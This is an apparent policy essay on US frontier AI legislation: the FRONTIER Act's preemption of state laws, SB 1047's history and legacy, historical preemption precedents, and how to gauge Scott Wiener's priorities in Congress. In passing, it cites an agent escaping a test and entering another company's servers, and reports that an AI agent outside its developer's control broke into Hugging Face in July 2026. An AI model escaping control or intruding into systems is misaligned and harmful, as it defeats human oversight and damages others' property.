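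- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must also submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation, which reports at least every six months.

The outside organisation must judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, which the Illinois auditor doesn't have to do. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is vague but does address safety. The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the states do. Its definition includes loss of control over a model even if nobody gets hurt, so an agent that escaped from a test and entered another company's servers would probably count.

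The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, a power with no state equivalent. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one would last 90 days and could be renewed by the secretary. A company that defied an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

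In exchange, section 9(b) bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" for outside audits, incident reporting, or disclosure of catastrophic risks. Unlike the June ban, this one has no end date.

The meaning of "new" could be litigated for years. California could argue that SB 53 was already in force when Congress acted, so its obligations aren't new. A developer could answer that "new" means anything beyond what the federal law requires. Rep. Lori Trahan's office wrote in its summary that the clause "is aimed at" laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which supports the developer's reading. But judges rely mainly on a statute's text, and the text doesn't name those laws.

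Timing is also a problem because the ban on state rules has no delayed start, while developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish a framework and complete their first audit. If the ban does reach existing laws, the country could go for months with neither state nor federal rules on those subjects. AVERI, which supports mandatory audits, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but asked Congress not to preempt state laws until their federal replacements are ready, according to a statement on Capitol Releases.

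The clause also leaves states more room than either side tends to mention. It doesn't mention whistleblowers, so the protections in California and Illinois would probably survive. It also doesn't clearly forbid a rule like the one New York gave up, which barred companies from releasing unreasonably dangerous models, because that rule isn't about disclosure, audits or reporting. A court might still find implied preemption, because Congress would have created a federal system for stopping dangerous models. State attorneys general could also choose to receive federal reports and sue to enforce the federal law. But they couldn't pursue a case if the U.S. attorney general sued the same company over the same violation, so a friendly administration could block a tougher state case by filing a lenient one.

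On 19 November Trahan published an outline that turns section 9(b) into a floor and adds disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop new models largely without people. Broadband Breakfast reported on 29 November that she had not released the full text, and Lau and colleagues wrote two days later that Obernolte had not signed on.

The change would save most of what advocates value in the state laws, but Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who decides whether a state law is "more protective" than the federal one and so survives. The Illinois audit is a hard case. Illinois uses a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue and ignores spending. Suppose two companies have trained frontier models. One has $600 million in annual revenue and has spent $700 million on AI over three years, while the other earned $100 million over the same three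 years and spent $2 billion on AI. Illinois would require an audit only of the first, and the July bill only of the second. If a court compared the two laws company by company, the Illinois duty might survive for the first company. If it compared them as a whole, it could decide that the federal law was stricter and strike down the Illinois audit altogether.

A drafter can prevent much of this. The clause could preserve any state requirement that a company can obey while also obeying the federal law. That is easier to judge than which law protects people more. The clause could also list the existing state laws it saves. Wiener negotiated the text of SB 53, so he should be well placed to notice what a floor clause leaves out.

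### Who can change the clause

Trahan can act first, because H.R. 9925 lapses on 3 January and she can reintroduce it with whatever preemption clause she likes. After that, the chair of Energy and Commerce has more power than she does, because the chair decides whether the committee takes up her bill and can put forward a rewritten version for markup. Committee members can amend that version, the Rules Committee can allow or refuse amendments on the floor, and the Senate can replace the clause.

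The Senate is the most likely place for a federal minimum to be turned back into a limit on how strict state laws can be, because Democrats need four Republican votes there and those Republicans may ask for such a limit. Democrats would then have to choose between a federal law with that limit and no federal law.

A House freshman can't settle that bargain, but members can make a concession harder by announcing early that they will vote against a ceiling. With 259 seats, Democrats can lose 41 votes and still pass a bill without Republicans. If 42 Democrats refuse to support a ceiling, the leadership needs Republican votes, which it might prefer not to depend on. Lieu has already said he would reject a ceiling. House Democrats elected him caucus chair in November, the party's fourth-highest post in the House. He is drafting his own bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, with a federal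 floor.

### A Congress crowded with AI bills

Democrats will control both chambers but won't have enough votes to override a veto. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) predicted in June that if Democrats won the House, the party's own framework would probably replace Trahan's bipartisan deal. Democrats have not agreed on that framework.

By mid-November the FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It competes with several other proposals, and Democrats don't have enough floor time for all their AI bills. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement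 until federal safeguards are in place. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has a framework that would require developers to report safety incidents promptly.

A select committee could bring the bills together. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, declined in October to rule one out. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a select committee to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer kept his post as Democratic leader by defeating Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer hasn't said whether he supports one.

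A select committee might not have much power. When Democrats took the House in 2019, they created one on the climate crisis that could hold hearings and publish recommendations but couldn't send bills to the floor or issue its own subpoenas. Three first-term Democrats did get seats on it, though, and a similar committee on AI would probably suit Wiener better than a low-ranking seat on a committee that rarely deals with the subject. Its reports would matter only if the chairs of the permanent committees wanted to use them, and some of those chairs are already trying to prevent the committee from being created.

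The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus doesn't need permission from committee chairs to act. Its leaders are Don Beyer, the Democrat George Whitesides of California and the Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas. They want it to help write bills. They also want it to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, using contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to explain to Congress what happened. A caucus can't amend a bill or compel anyone to testify, but if members are confused in the days after a serious incident, those with a credible explanation and a bill already drafted may have far more influence than usual.

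### The president's weight

Trump can veto a bill, and he controls the departments that would carry it out. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on AI companies. It has preferred voluntary arrangements, such as the federal reviews of new frontier models that an executive order set up in June.

The most prominent of these is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

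The accord could help either side in Congress. Opponents of a law can say that the companies have already agreed to outside auditors, so no law is needed. Supporters can answer that a company that has promised to hire an auditor has little reason to object when a law requires one. The supporters' argument is better, since a voluntary promise is least reliable when a company is under pressure to break it. But their argument justifies only a modest law, because the accord gives the government no power to stop a release. A member who wants that power will have to find another way to win over Republicans.

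Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, Trump's appointees would decide how strong it was. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary who writes the rules, without Senate confirmation. An outside assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary wouldn't have to act. The bill would also make the secretary's emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of that risk. This would protect companies from improvised orders, but it would also leave the rest of the federal government unable to use other powers for that purpose if the secretary refused to act.

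Congress could reduce this dependence by requiring the secretary to answer an assessor's warning in writing by a deadline, or by giving the new office a Senate-confirmed head. An expert member can propose both changes, though Trump would have to sign a bill that limited his own officials.

### Does one more ally still matter?

One more vote in the House probably won't matter much. The budget bill with the 2025 moratorium cleared the House by a single vote, but Democrats will now have dozens to spare. Wiener's main opponent was also a Democrat and would probably have voted the same way on most AI bills.

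One more drafter could matter more. Only a few members know the subject in detail, and most of them have other duties. Lieu will be in the leadership, and Beyer already runs a caucus. The bills they have produced contain mistakes that a careful reader can find in an afternoon. Outside groups can point out such problems to the sponsors, as AVERI's comments on the FRONTIER Act show, but they can't offer an amendment or ask for a favour in return for a vote.

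Wiener's value will therefore depend a good deal on his committees. A seat on Energy and Commerce would let him amend the preemption clause himself. Without one, he would have to work through Trahan, Lieu or another member who has more power than he does and a bill of their own to protect. He could still help them, and he has said he opposes broad preemption of state AI laws. Advocates in Washington can improve his chances of a useful seat by asking members of the steering committee now, before it fills the seats, to put him on a committee that will receive the bills.

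## Do state laws help or hinder a later federal law?

State legislators wrote most of the FRONTIER Act's main duties into bills before anyone in Congress did. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to publish a safety plan, report incidents and undergo a yearly independent audit.

Most simply, a state can give Congress legal wording that has already been tested. A state that has enforced its law for a year or two can also provide evidence, such as what an audit costs and whether auditors find anything. And because companies dislike rules that differ from state to state, state laws can win a federal bill some extra votes.

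But companies that want a single rule may support a weak federal law because it overrides the state laws. A demanding state bill can also create early opposition by giving companies a reason to hire lobbyists and fund campaigns. Congress has faced this situation with several earlier technologies, and the results have varied a lot.

### Car emissions

California set the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s because of smog in Los Angeles. Carmakers opposed the limits and, after they became law, argued that California was a special case and other states didn't need to follow. The companies asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering rules of their own, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins. Congress authorised federal emission rules in 1965 and overrode state ones in 1967, but it let California, which already had rules,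 seek a waiver to keep setting its own.

In 1977 Congress also let other states adopt California's standards, and more than a dozen eventually did. But in June 2025 Trump signed congressional resolutions cancelling three of California's waivers, including the one that allowed its plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. California and other states sued.

This is the most encouraging precedent for safety advocates. As in that case, a few large companies sell frontier AI to the whole country, California acted first, and New York followed. The precedent also suggests that a state is in a better position if its law is already working when Congress acts. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) includes waivers among the ways Congress could set federal AI standards without excluding the states.

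But a carmaker can sell a cleaner car in California and a dirtier one elsewhere, whereas a frontier developer generally trains one model for everybody. A California exception for AI would therefore affect the whole country, and companies would have more reason to fight it. Regulators could also measure exhaust emissions, but they have no comparable measure of catastrophic risk.

Companies may also put less pressure on Congress over AI than carmakers did over cars. Carmakers went to Congress because they feared conflicting state rules, but the three frontier AI laws are nearly the same. This similarity helps the laws in court, but it also gives companies less reason to want a federal replacement. If New York and Illinois had written contradictory audit standards, more companies would probably be asking for a federal law now, and they would want it to set a ceiling on state rules.

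### Food labels

Congress has stopped states from setting their own rules for two kinds of food label, with very different results. In the late 1980s many states were considering their own rules on nutrition labels, and manufacturers lobbied Congress to override them. State leaders feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement. Congress responded in 1990 with tough labelling rules that states could enforce but not change. Consumers in every state got the standard nutrition label, so they lost little from the ban on separate state rules.

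By contrast, the federal standard for labelling genetically modified food was weaker than the state laws before it. Vermont passed its law in 2014. Connecticut and Maine had passed similar ones that would start only if enough other states joined, and about half the states had bills or ballot measures pending. The federal standard displaced the state laws in July 2016, weeks after Vermont's took effect, but didn't become mandatory until 2022, so for more than five years companies had no state or federal duty to label. The standard also lets companies put the information behind a code that shoppers have to scan.

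Part of the explanation is that the warning Vermont wanted was hard to justify on safety grounds. Most experts thought genetically modified food posed no additional risk, and many people thought prominent labels would mislead shoppers. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that Congress has good reason to rein in a single state only if its rule is both flawed and likely to become the national standard. In September 2025 they thought no state AI law met both conditions.

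Frontier AI laws have a stronger factual basis than Vermont's law did. Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, but the developers acknowledge serious risks, as Senator Wiener's office pointed out after the 2024 veto. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also looks more like the nutrition law, because its duties are stricter than the states' and state attorneys general could help enforce it. The Vermont case is still a warning, because once one law was in force and others were likely, Congress took only weeks to finish a weak replacement, with votes from both parties.

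Some opponents of state AI laws would prefer something closer to the 1978 law that reduced federal regulation of airlines and barred states from regulating their "rates, routes, or services". But that law concerned prices and competition. It left federal safety rules for aircraft in place, and frontier AI has no equivalent rules.

### Data privacy

California passed a general data privacy law in 2018, and about twenty states had one by 2025. Congress still hasn't passed one. It came closest in July 2022, when the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 53–2 for a bill that would have overridden most of the state laws. Both no votes came from California Democrats. Speaker Nancy Pelosi objected that the bill didn't guarantee the protections Californians already had, and the House never voted on it.

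State privacy laws created demand for a federal law and then helped to block it. Californians kept their protections, but people in about thirty states still have no general privacy law. Many of the states that passed laws later copied Virginia's 2021 law rather than California's, which is stricter on companies.

The comparison with frontier AI is uncomfortably close, because the same committee would handle a frontier AI bill and preemption is again the main obstacle. But frontier AI laws cover only a handful of companies, while privacy laws affect businesses of every kind. The privacy bill also ran into a dispute over whether individuals could sue companies. None of the frontier AI laws lets individuals sue over the publication and reporting requirements.

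A deadlock in Congress over AI safety would also do less harm than one over data privacy, because a safety plan published in California is useful to people in other states, who aren't helped by a Californian's right to have personal data deleted.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, as well as some expensive modified versions. Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it.

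The developer couldn't release the model, or use it for anything beyond training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from weapons such as biological ones. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from acts by the model that would be serious crimes if a person committed them.

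The bill would have let the attorney general ask a court to order a company to stop breaking the law. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a later violation. A company that spent $1 billion on that computing power would have faced a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. The bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check who was buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

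The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August 2024, according to an encyclopedia article, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Senate agreed 30–9 the next day, a vote the European Audiovisual Observatory also records. Overriding a veto would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, and California's legislature hadn't overridden one for more than forty years.

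By then, the opponents of SB 1047 included OpenAI, Meta, prominent AI researchers and, "unusually", members of Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024). Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken American leadership in technology. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), industry groups called the harms "theoretical" and the cost to California's economy "all too real". KQED reported that the bill also had famous supporters, including Elon Musk.

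In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* of 29 September, Newsom (2024) complained that the bill selected models by cost and computing power rather than by how people used them. He warned that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. But he also wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

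Newsom's complaint about size probably wasn't decisive. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers models based on computing power and places most of its duties on companies with high revenue. The two bills differ more in how much they require of developers.

### Objections from California's own Democrats

Zoe Lofgren, a San Jose Democrat, was then the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, one of the two committees that later received the FRONTIER Act. She set out her objections to Wiener on 7 August 2024 in a letter published by the House Science Committee (2024):

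- The bill relied on tests and standards that scientists hadn't yet developed.
- It concentrated on hypothetical catastrophes while largely ignoring harms that people already suffered, such as discrimination and misinformation.
- Companies would stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, because they would be liable for other people's misuse.
- Entrepreneurs wouldn't build products on a model that its developer could switch off at any time.
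- Companies might leave California or withhold models from it, as Meta had recently withheld some from Europe.

Wiener replied four days later. He said that the developers themselves had identified the risk of AI-assisted weapons, and that other California bills already dealt with deepfakes and discrimination. He argued that waiting for perfectly clear standards would mean never passing a law. He added that the shutdown duty applied only to models in the developer's possession, and that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, so developers couldn't avoid it by moving away. He also said that, apart from a law on TikTok, Congress hadn't passed major technology legislation since computers used floppy disks.

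Wiener was right about shutdown, since the bill's definition covers only models and copies "controlled by a developer". Lofgren had a better point about open models. The release ban also covered copies that other people had modified, so a company that published a model would have had to consider what others might do with it. Her complaint about standards is still valid in 2026, because nobody has settled what an auditor of frontier AI should measure. Her complaint that the risks were hypothetical is weaker now, because in July 2026 an AI agent acting outside its developer's control broke into Hugging Face, though nobody died.

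On 15 August eight California Democrats in the House, including Lofgren and Eshoo, wrote to Newsom against the bill. The Assembly then weakened it. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) welcomed some of the changes in a second letter, to the Assembly's speaker, but still asked legislators to reject the bill. They noted that they had defended California's privacy laws and its exemption from federal car emission rules, but they thought the states should defer to Congress on AI, partly because Californians could download an open model released in another state even if California restricted it. That argument is fair for developers with no business in California but weaker for the largest American ones, which want to sell there.

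Pelosi, who held the San Francisco seat that Wiener has now won, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed", according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that she urged Newsom not to sign it. Some people suspected she was protecting her daughter, who might have run against Wiener for the seat. Pelosi denied this on KQED, saying her position had "nothing to do with elections".

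It is hard to tell how much Pelosi influenced Newsom. On the prediction market Manifold, the chance that he would sign fell from 50 to 35 percent after she spoke out, but that reflects only traders' guesses. After the veto, she thanked him for helping small entrepreneurs and academics rather than "big tech", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), although big technology companies had also lobbied for a veto.

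Lofgren also praised the veto, saying in the House Science Committee's *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that the issue belonged at the federal level and that Congress was "moving" on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation tried to hold the bill's opponents in Congress to this. MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* describes a letter asking them to pass the parts of SB 1047 they had said they liked, such as whistleblower protection. More than two years later, Congress has not passed a law on frontier safety. Leaving the issue to Congress meant there were no binding rules anywhere in the country until SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

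Some of the opponents have since changed their positions. Ro Khanna signed the August letter, but he now plans a bill on self-improving models that goes well beyond anything in SB 1047. A member who opposed a state bill in 2024 won't necessarily oppose a federal one in 2027.

### What later laws took from SB 1047

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on frontier AI policy, which they finished in June 2025. Wiener used SB 53 to carry out the report's recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor".

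SB 53 had been stronger a few months earlier. Amendments removed independent audits due to start in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The Senate had passed an earlier version 37–0, and Anthropic supported the bill. Several trade groups remained opposed or wanted further amendments.

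The table follows the main provisions of SB 1047 into the three laws on the books at the end of 2026.

| Provision in SB 1047 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Kept in all three laws, but the company decides how strict it is |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Revived in New York's 2025 bill, then repealed; absent from California and Illinois |
| Ability to shut a model down | Dropped everywhere |
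| Yearly independent audit | Cut from the California and New York bills; required in Illinois from 2028 |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
| Whistleblower protection, including contractors | Narrower in California and Illinois; absent from New York |
| Customer checks by companies renting out computing power | Dropped everywhere |
| Fines based on the cost of training | Replaced with fixed maximums |
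| State board of experts | Dropped in California; New York created an enforcement office instead |

Some of the borrowing is visible in the details. SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident after learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it had happened. California dropped that deadline, but New York and Illinois use 72 hours and a similar test. New York's 2025 bill set maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, exactly the amounts SB 1047's percentages produce for a $100 million model, the cheapest it normally covered. The ideas probably spread through people as well as text, since two groups that sponsored SB 1047, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53.

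A revived provision can still be weaker than the original. SB 1047's auditor would have checked whether a company had met all its duties, including the duty to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. The Illinois auditor mostly checks whether the company followed a plan it wrote itself.

Copying can also weaken a stronger law, as happened when New York rewrote its law on the model of SB 53, California's compromise. Illinois legislators started from much the same text but added an audit requirement. The outcomes differed mainly because the states had different governors.

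Not every state law spreads. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination came out of a multistate working group, but that no other state had passed one like it by September 2025. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, and Texas legislators narrowed another before passing it. The frontier laws probably spread more easily because they require less and apply to far fewer companies.

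### Did SB 1047 do more good than harm?

People who wanted SB 1047 still disagree about whether it helped. Critics say it united the technology industry against AI-safety laws. Andreessen Horowitz fought the bill in 2024 and later helped fund Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposed Alex Bores. Even after SB 1047 had failed, supporters of federal preemption cited it as the kind of state law that could affect the whole country. A modest transparency bill in 2024 might also have become law a year earlier than SB 53 and made fewer enemies.

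The bill's defenders reply that its ideas survived the veto. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), released the day he announced the veto, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action claimed that the bill had brought AI safety to the "forefront of a national movement". Those groups had sponsored the bill, so their claim is weak evidence, and the later laws are better evidence. Newsom convened his expert group because he had vetoed SB 1047, and the group's report gave legislators something he had already half-endorsed. SB 1047, the harsher bill, probably also made SB 53 look moderate to legislators and to companies such as Anthropic.

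The critics may be overstating how much SB 1047 contributed to the industry's hostility. Companies also faced state bills on subjects from deepfakes to hiring, and the ten-year moratorium was aimed at those too. They would probably have organised against the states without SB 1047. Their campaign has been expensive for safety advocates, but it hadn't produced a federal override by December 2026, and it didn't stop Illinois from passing an audit requirement.

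SB 1047 probably did more good than harm. That judgement would have to change if in 2027 Congress passed a weak standard that states could not exceed, because the standard could override the laws that grew out of SB 1047 while the opposition the bill provoked remained.

The bill did less to advance its most ambitious provision, the release ban, which has not survived in any state. A legislator who wants to try again would need either a governor willing to defend the ban against the same companies or enough votes to override a veto.

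## How can one judge what a politician will prioritise in a new office?

Scott Wiener is leaving the office in which he fought for SB 1047 and passed SB 53. Advocates who want him to continue that work in the House need to know whether he agrees with them, whether he will put AI safety ahead of his other causes, and whether he will be able to act on it. A representative who cares about AI above everything else can do little without a useful committee seat. Even with that seat, a representative who agrees with advocates on every point may still spend the year on health care, and one who cares deeply about AI but wants weaker rules will oppose them.

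A politician's ability to act on an issue is the easiest thing to check, because committee seats and party control are public. Whether they agree with advocates is usually easy to check too, since politicians publish positions and cast votes. How high they rank the issue is harder to find out. Politicians don't like to tell supporters that their cause is a low priority, so outsiders have to infer its rank from what the politician gives up for it.

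### Costly signals and cheap ones

The best evidence is that a politician has kept pushing a bill against strong opposition and at political risk to themselves, because one who doesn't care much will usually drop it. In 2024 Wiener kept pushing SB 1047 although Nancy Pelosi opposed it and many people expected him to run for her seat. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, Ball criticised the bill but described Wiener as defending it "in the face of overwhelming resistance". Wiener's allies say the same, and because both sides agree, this account is probably true.

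Alex Bores did something similar in Albany. The leaders of each chamber in New York decide which bills get a vote, and technology companies were lobbying hard against the RAISE Act. Eric Neyman, who urged people worried about AI to donate to both men, wrote that Bores had built up enough goodwill with those leaders to get a vote anyway, and that he used a lot of it.

But a fight can also help a politician. SB 1047 made Wiener a national figure and won him donors who care about AI safety. Some wealthy technology leaders also backed his campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat*. Anyone who counts only the enemies he made will overestimate how much the bill hurt him. Outsiders also learn about lost goodwill mainly from a politician's staff and allies, who have reason to exaggerate it. Neyman's account of both men relied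 partly on conversations with advocates who had worked with them.

Returning to an issue after a defeat is nearly as good a sign. Wiener introduced SB 53 the year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Since losing his primary, Bores has been raising money for Who Decides, his nonprofit on AI policy, when he could have gone back to a well-paid job in technology.

But a politician's persistence on one cause has to be compared with their persistence on others, and Wiener has been at least as persistent on housing as on AI. He tried to allow taller housing near public transport in 2018, tried again with a bill that failed in January 2020, and succeeded in 2025 with SB 79. His return to AI after one veto may therefore reflect his temperament more than the priority he gives AI.

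Mastering a bill's details takes time, and a politician can't delegate all of that work. Bores took hostile questions about the RAISE Act on the Assembly floor, and advocates told Neyman that Wiener had helped to craft SB 53 himself, whereas many legislators carry bills written by lobby groups. Detailed knowledge shows that a politician has worked on a subject, but not which side they are on or whether they will keep working on it.

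Committee requests are a better guide in Washington, because seats are scarce. Financial Services, which handles housing, and Energy and Commerce are both among the Democrats' five exclusive committees, so if Wiener asks for one as his first choice, he is giving up the other. He has also said he wants to join a select committee on AI, but he would give up very little to do so, since that seat would probably be in addition to his permanent ones. Requests are mostly private, so advocates will have to ask his staff or the members who fill the seats. The seat he gets is weaker evidence of what he wants, because his party's leaders may have turned down his first choice.

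Hiring is also evidence of a politician's priorities. A House member may employ up to 18 permanent staff, but many of them help constituents in the district, so perhaps three to five work on legislation. Giving one of those jobs to an AI specialist suggests that the member takes the subject seriously. Hosting a technology fellow paid for by an outside programme is weaker evidence, because the member only has to provide a desk.

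Campaign platforms and public statements are the least reliable evidence of what a politician will prioritise. Anyone can publish a platform, and a politician can speak to one audience about AI and to another about rent on the same day.

### Do members do what they campaigned on?

Candidates' campaign advertisements give some indication of what they will prioritise in office, even though talking about an issue commits them to little. Tracy Sulkin, a political scientist at the University of Illinois, compared winning candidates' television advertisements with what they then did in Congress. She covered 391 House winners and 84 Senate winners from the 1998, 2000 and 2002 elections, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *News flash*. Her team coded the advertisements, and the bills each winner introduced or co-sponsored in the next term, for 18 issues. On 14 of those issues,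 members who had talked about the issue in their advertisements were significantly more active on it than members who hadn't, even in her strictest model.

Sulkin found no difference in later activity on an issue between candidates who had published a detailed plan and those who had only said they cared. She explains in the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Do a candidate's promises match their deeds when elected?* that candidates become specific when a race is close, whatever their interest in the subject. Candidates who only attacked an opponent on an issue were no more active on it later than those who never mentioned it.

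The fact that Wiener and Bores raised AI at all is evidence of commitment, but the length of their AI plans is not, because both published them during hard races. Sulkin also found that members in fairly safe seats kept their promises more often than vulnerable ones, except for a small group who hardly ever faced an opponent. Wiener's seat is safe for Democrats, but the top two candidates in a California primary advance to the general election regardless of party, so another Democrat could challenge him in November 2028.

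These findings are less useful for ranking a member's priorities. Sulkin counted a promise as kept if the member introduced or co-sponsored a single bill on the subject before the next campaign, so a member who campaigned on twenty issues could meet that standard on all twenty. Wiener will almost certainly put his name to an AI bill, but it is less clear whether he will keep working on it when he also has a housing bill to work on.

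Some bills have no chance of passing, and members write them to show voters what they stand for. *Message Legislation and the Politics of Virtue Signaling* (Gibbs, Crosson and Cameron, 2021) calls these "message bills". Its examples include the repeated attempts to repeal the Affordable Care Act while Barack Obama was president. A message bill and a serious one look the same when they are introduced, but the sponsor of a serious bill then starts rewriting it to win votes. Wiener did that with both of his AI bills, giving up provisions that his supporters wanted.

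Campaign language is also weak evidence of ability. More than a third of the representatives first elected since 2000 campaigned on working with the other party, and they became more effective lawmakers than those who didn't, especially in their early terms. Bores told Axios, in *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan*, that he hoped AI policy would be "very bipartisan". Wiener ran mainly on fighting Trump, which is close to a requirement for a Democrat in San Francisco.

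### Does a state record carry over?

Much of the case for Wiener rests on his record in Sacramento, but there is little research on whether such a record predicts a member's priorities in Congress. Volden and Wiseman's finding about professional state legislatures concerns skill at advancing bills rather than priorities. Meisels writes in *Campaign Agendas and Issue Group Strategy in Congressional Primaries* that it is "unclear" how far state or mayoral records predict federal priorities.

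Meisels shows that candidates rarely change their themes. She checked the issue pages on the campaign websites of House primary candidates from 2016 to 2022 for nine subjects, including guns, abortion and the environment. For each subject, more than 75 percent of candidates in each party did the same as in the previous election, either including it or leaving it out. This is mild evidence that Wiener will still campaign on AI in 2028, though AI wasn't one of the nine subjects and Meisels excluded nonpartisan primaries such as California's.

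A legislator's priorities will probably change somewhat after a move from a state legislature to Congress. Wiener has written more than 100 California laws, on subjects from drug prices to net neutrality. In Sacramento he could work on both AI and housing, so he seldom had to choose between them. A House member may get only one or two significant measures into law in a term. His state record therefore shows which issues he cares about, but not which he would choose if he could pursue only two.

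### What a donation buys

The best experiment on campaign donations suggests that they get advocates a meeting, though advocates sometimes hope that money will also decide a politician's priorities. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal organisation that wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. It asked for meetings with 191 House offices, covering every member of one party who hadn't already co-sponsored the bill. In each district, about a dozen of its supporters, all of them campaign donors, agreed to attend.

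Some offices, chosen at random, learned that the visitors were donors, while the others learned only that the visitors were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times more often when they knew that donors were coming. Because the choice of offices was random, differences between the members can't explain this result.

The visitors hadn't necessarily given to the member they wanted to meet, and they weren't famous or especially rich. In an article for the Scholars Strategy Network, Kalla and Broockman suggest that big donors get access even more easily. They also cautioned, as The Washington Times (2014) reported, that one experiment can't show why officials prefer donors. For example, an office may hope for a contribution, or it may think that a group that mentions its donors is more serious about the bill.

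A meeting is useful to an advocate who has a good amendment to offer, but it is much less than a change in what the member works on, which the experiment didn't measure. Neyman thought donations would make Wiener more willing to take on another hard fight, but he attributed only about 15 percent of their total value to this effect and most of the rest to improving Wiener's chance of winning the seat.

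A politician also can't tell from a donation alone why the donor gave. One reader of Neyman's argument had given the maximum to both candidates and liked Wiener partly for his work on housing. Another asked whether donors should tell the campaign why they were giving, noting that Wiener's first $1 million was equivalent to only about 143 donations of the $7,000 maximum, so people worried about AI could be a noticeable share of his large donors. Neyman had arranged a special link so that the campaign would know their reason. Without something like it, Wiener might reasonably think they were giving because of his housing record.

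Donors can make the mistake of continuing to fund politicians for what they say, regardless of what they do in office. Meisels found that political action committees focused on one issue gave more to candidates who campaigned on it, and that their contributions followed what members said in campaigns more closely than what they did in Congress. An AI-safety donor who wants to influence a member's priorities should review the member's first year of work before deciding whether to give again.

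### The forecasts for Wiener and Bores

In October 2025 Neyman was confident that Bores would make AI safety one of his top priorities in Congress. He was less sure about Wiener, who he guessed would put housing and economic growth first because he would have to be choosier in Congress than in Sacramento. Neyman thought safety could well become Wiener's first priority if AI became a leading public issue.

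He turned this into numbers. He guessed that having Wiener in Congress would be 70 percent as good for AI safety as having Bores there. He also assumed that half of Bores's value came from the chance of higher office later, and that Wiener was one and a half times as likely to reach it. That gave:

value of Wiener relative to Bores = (0.5 × 0.7) + (0.5 × 1.5 × 0.7) = 0.875

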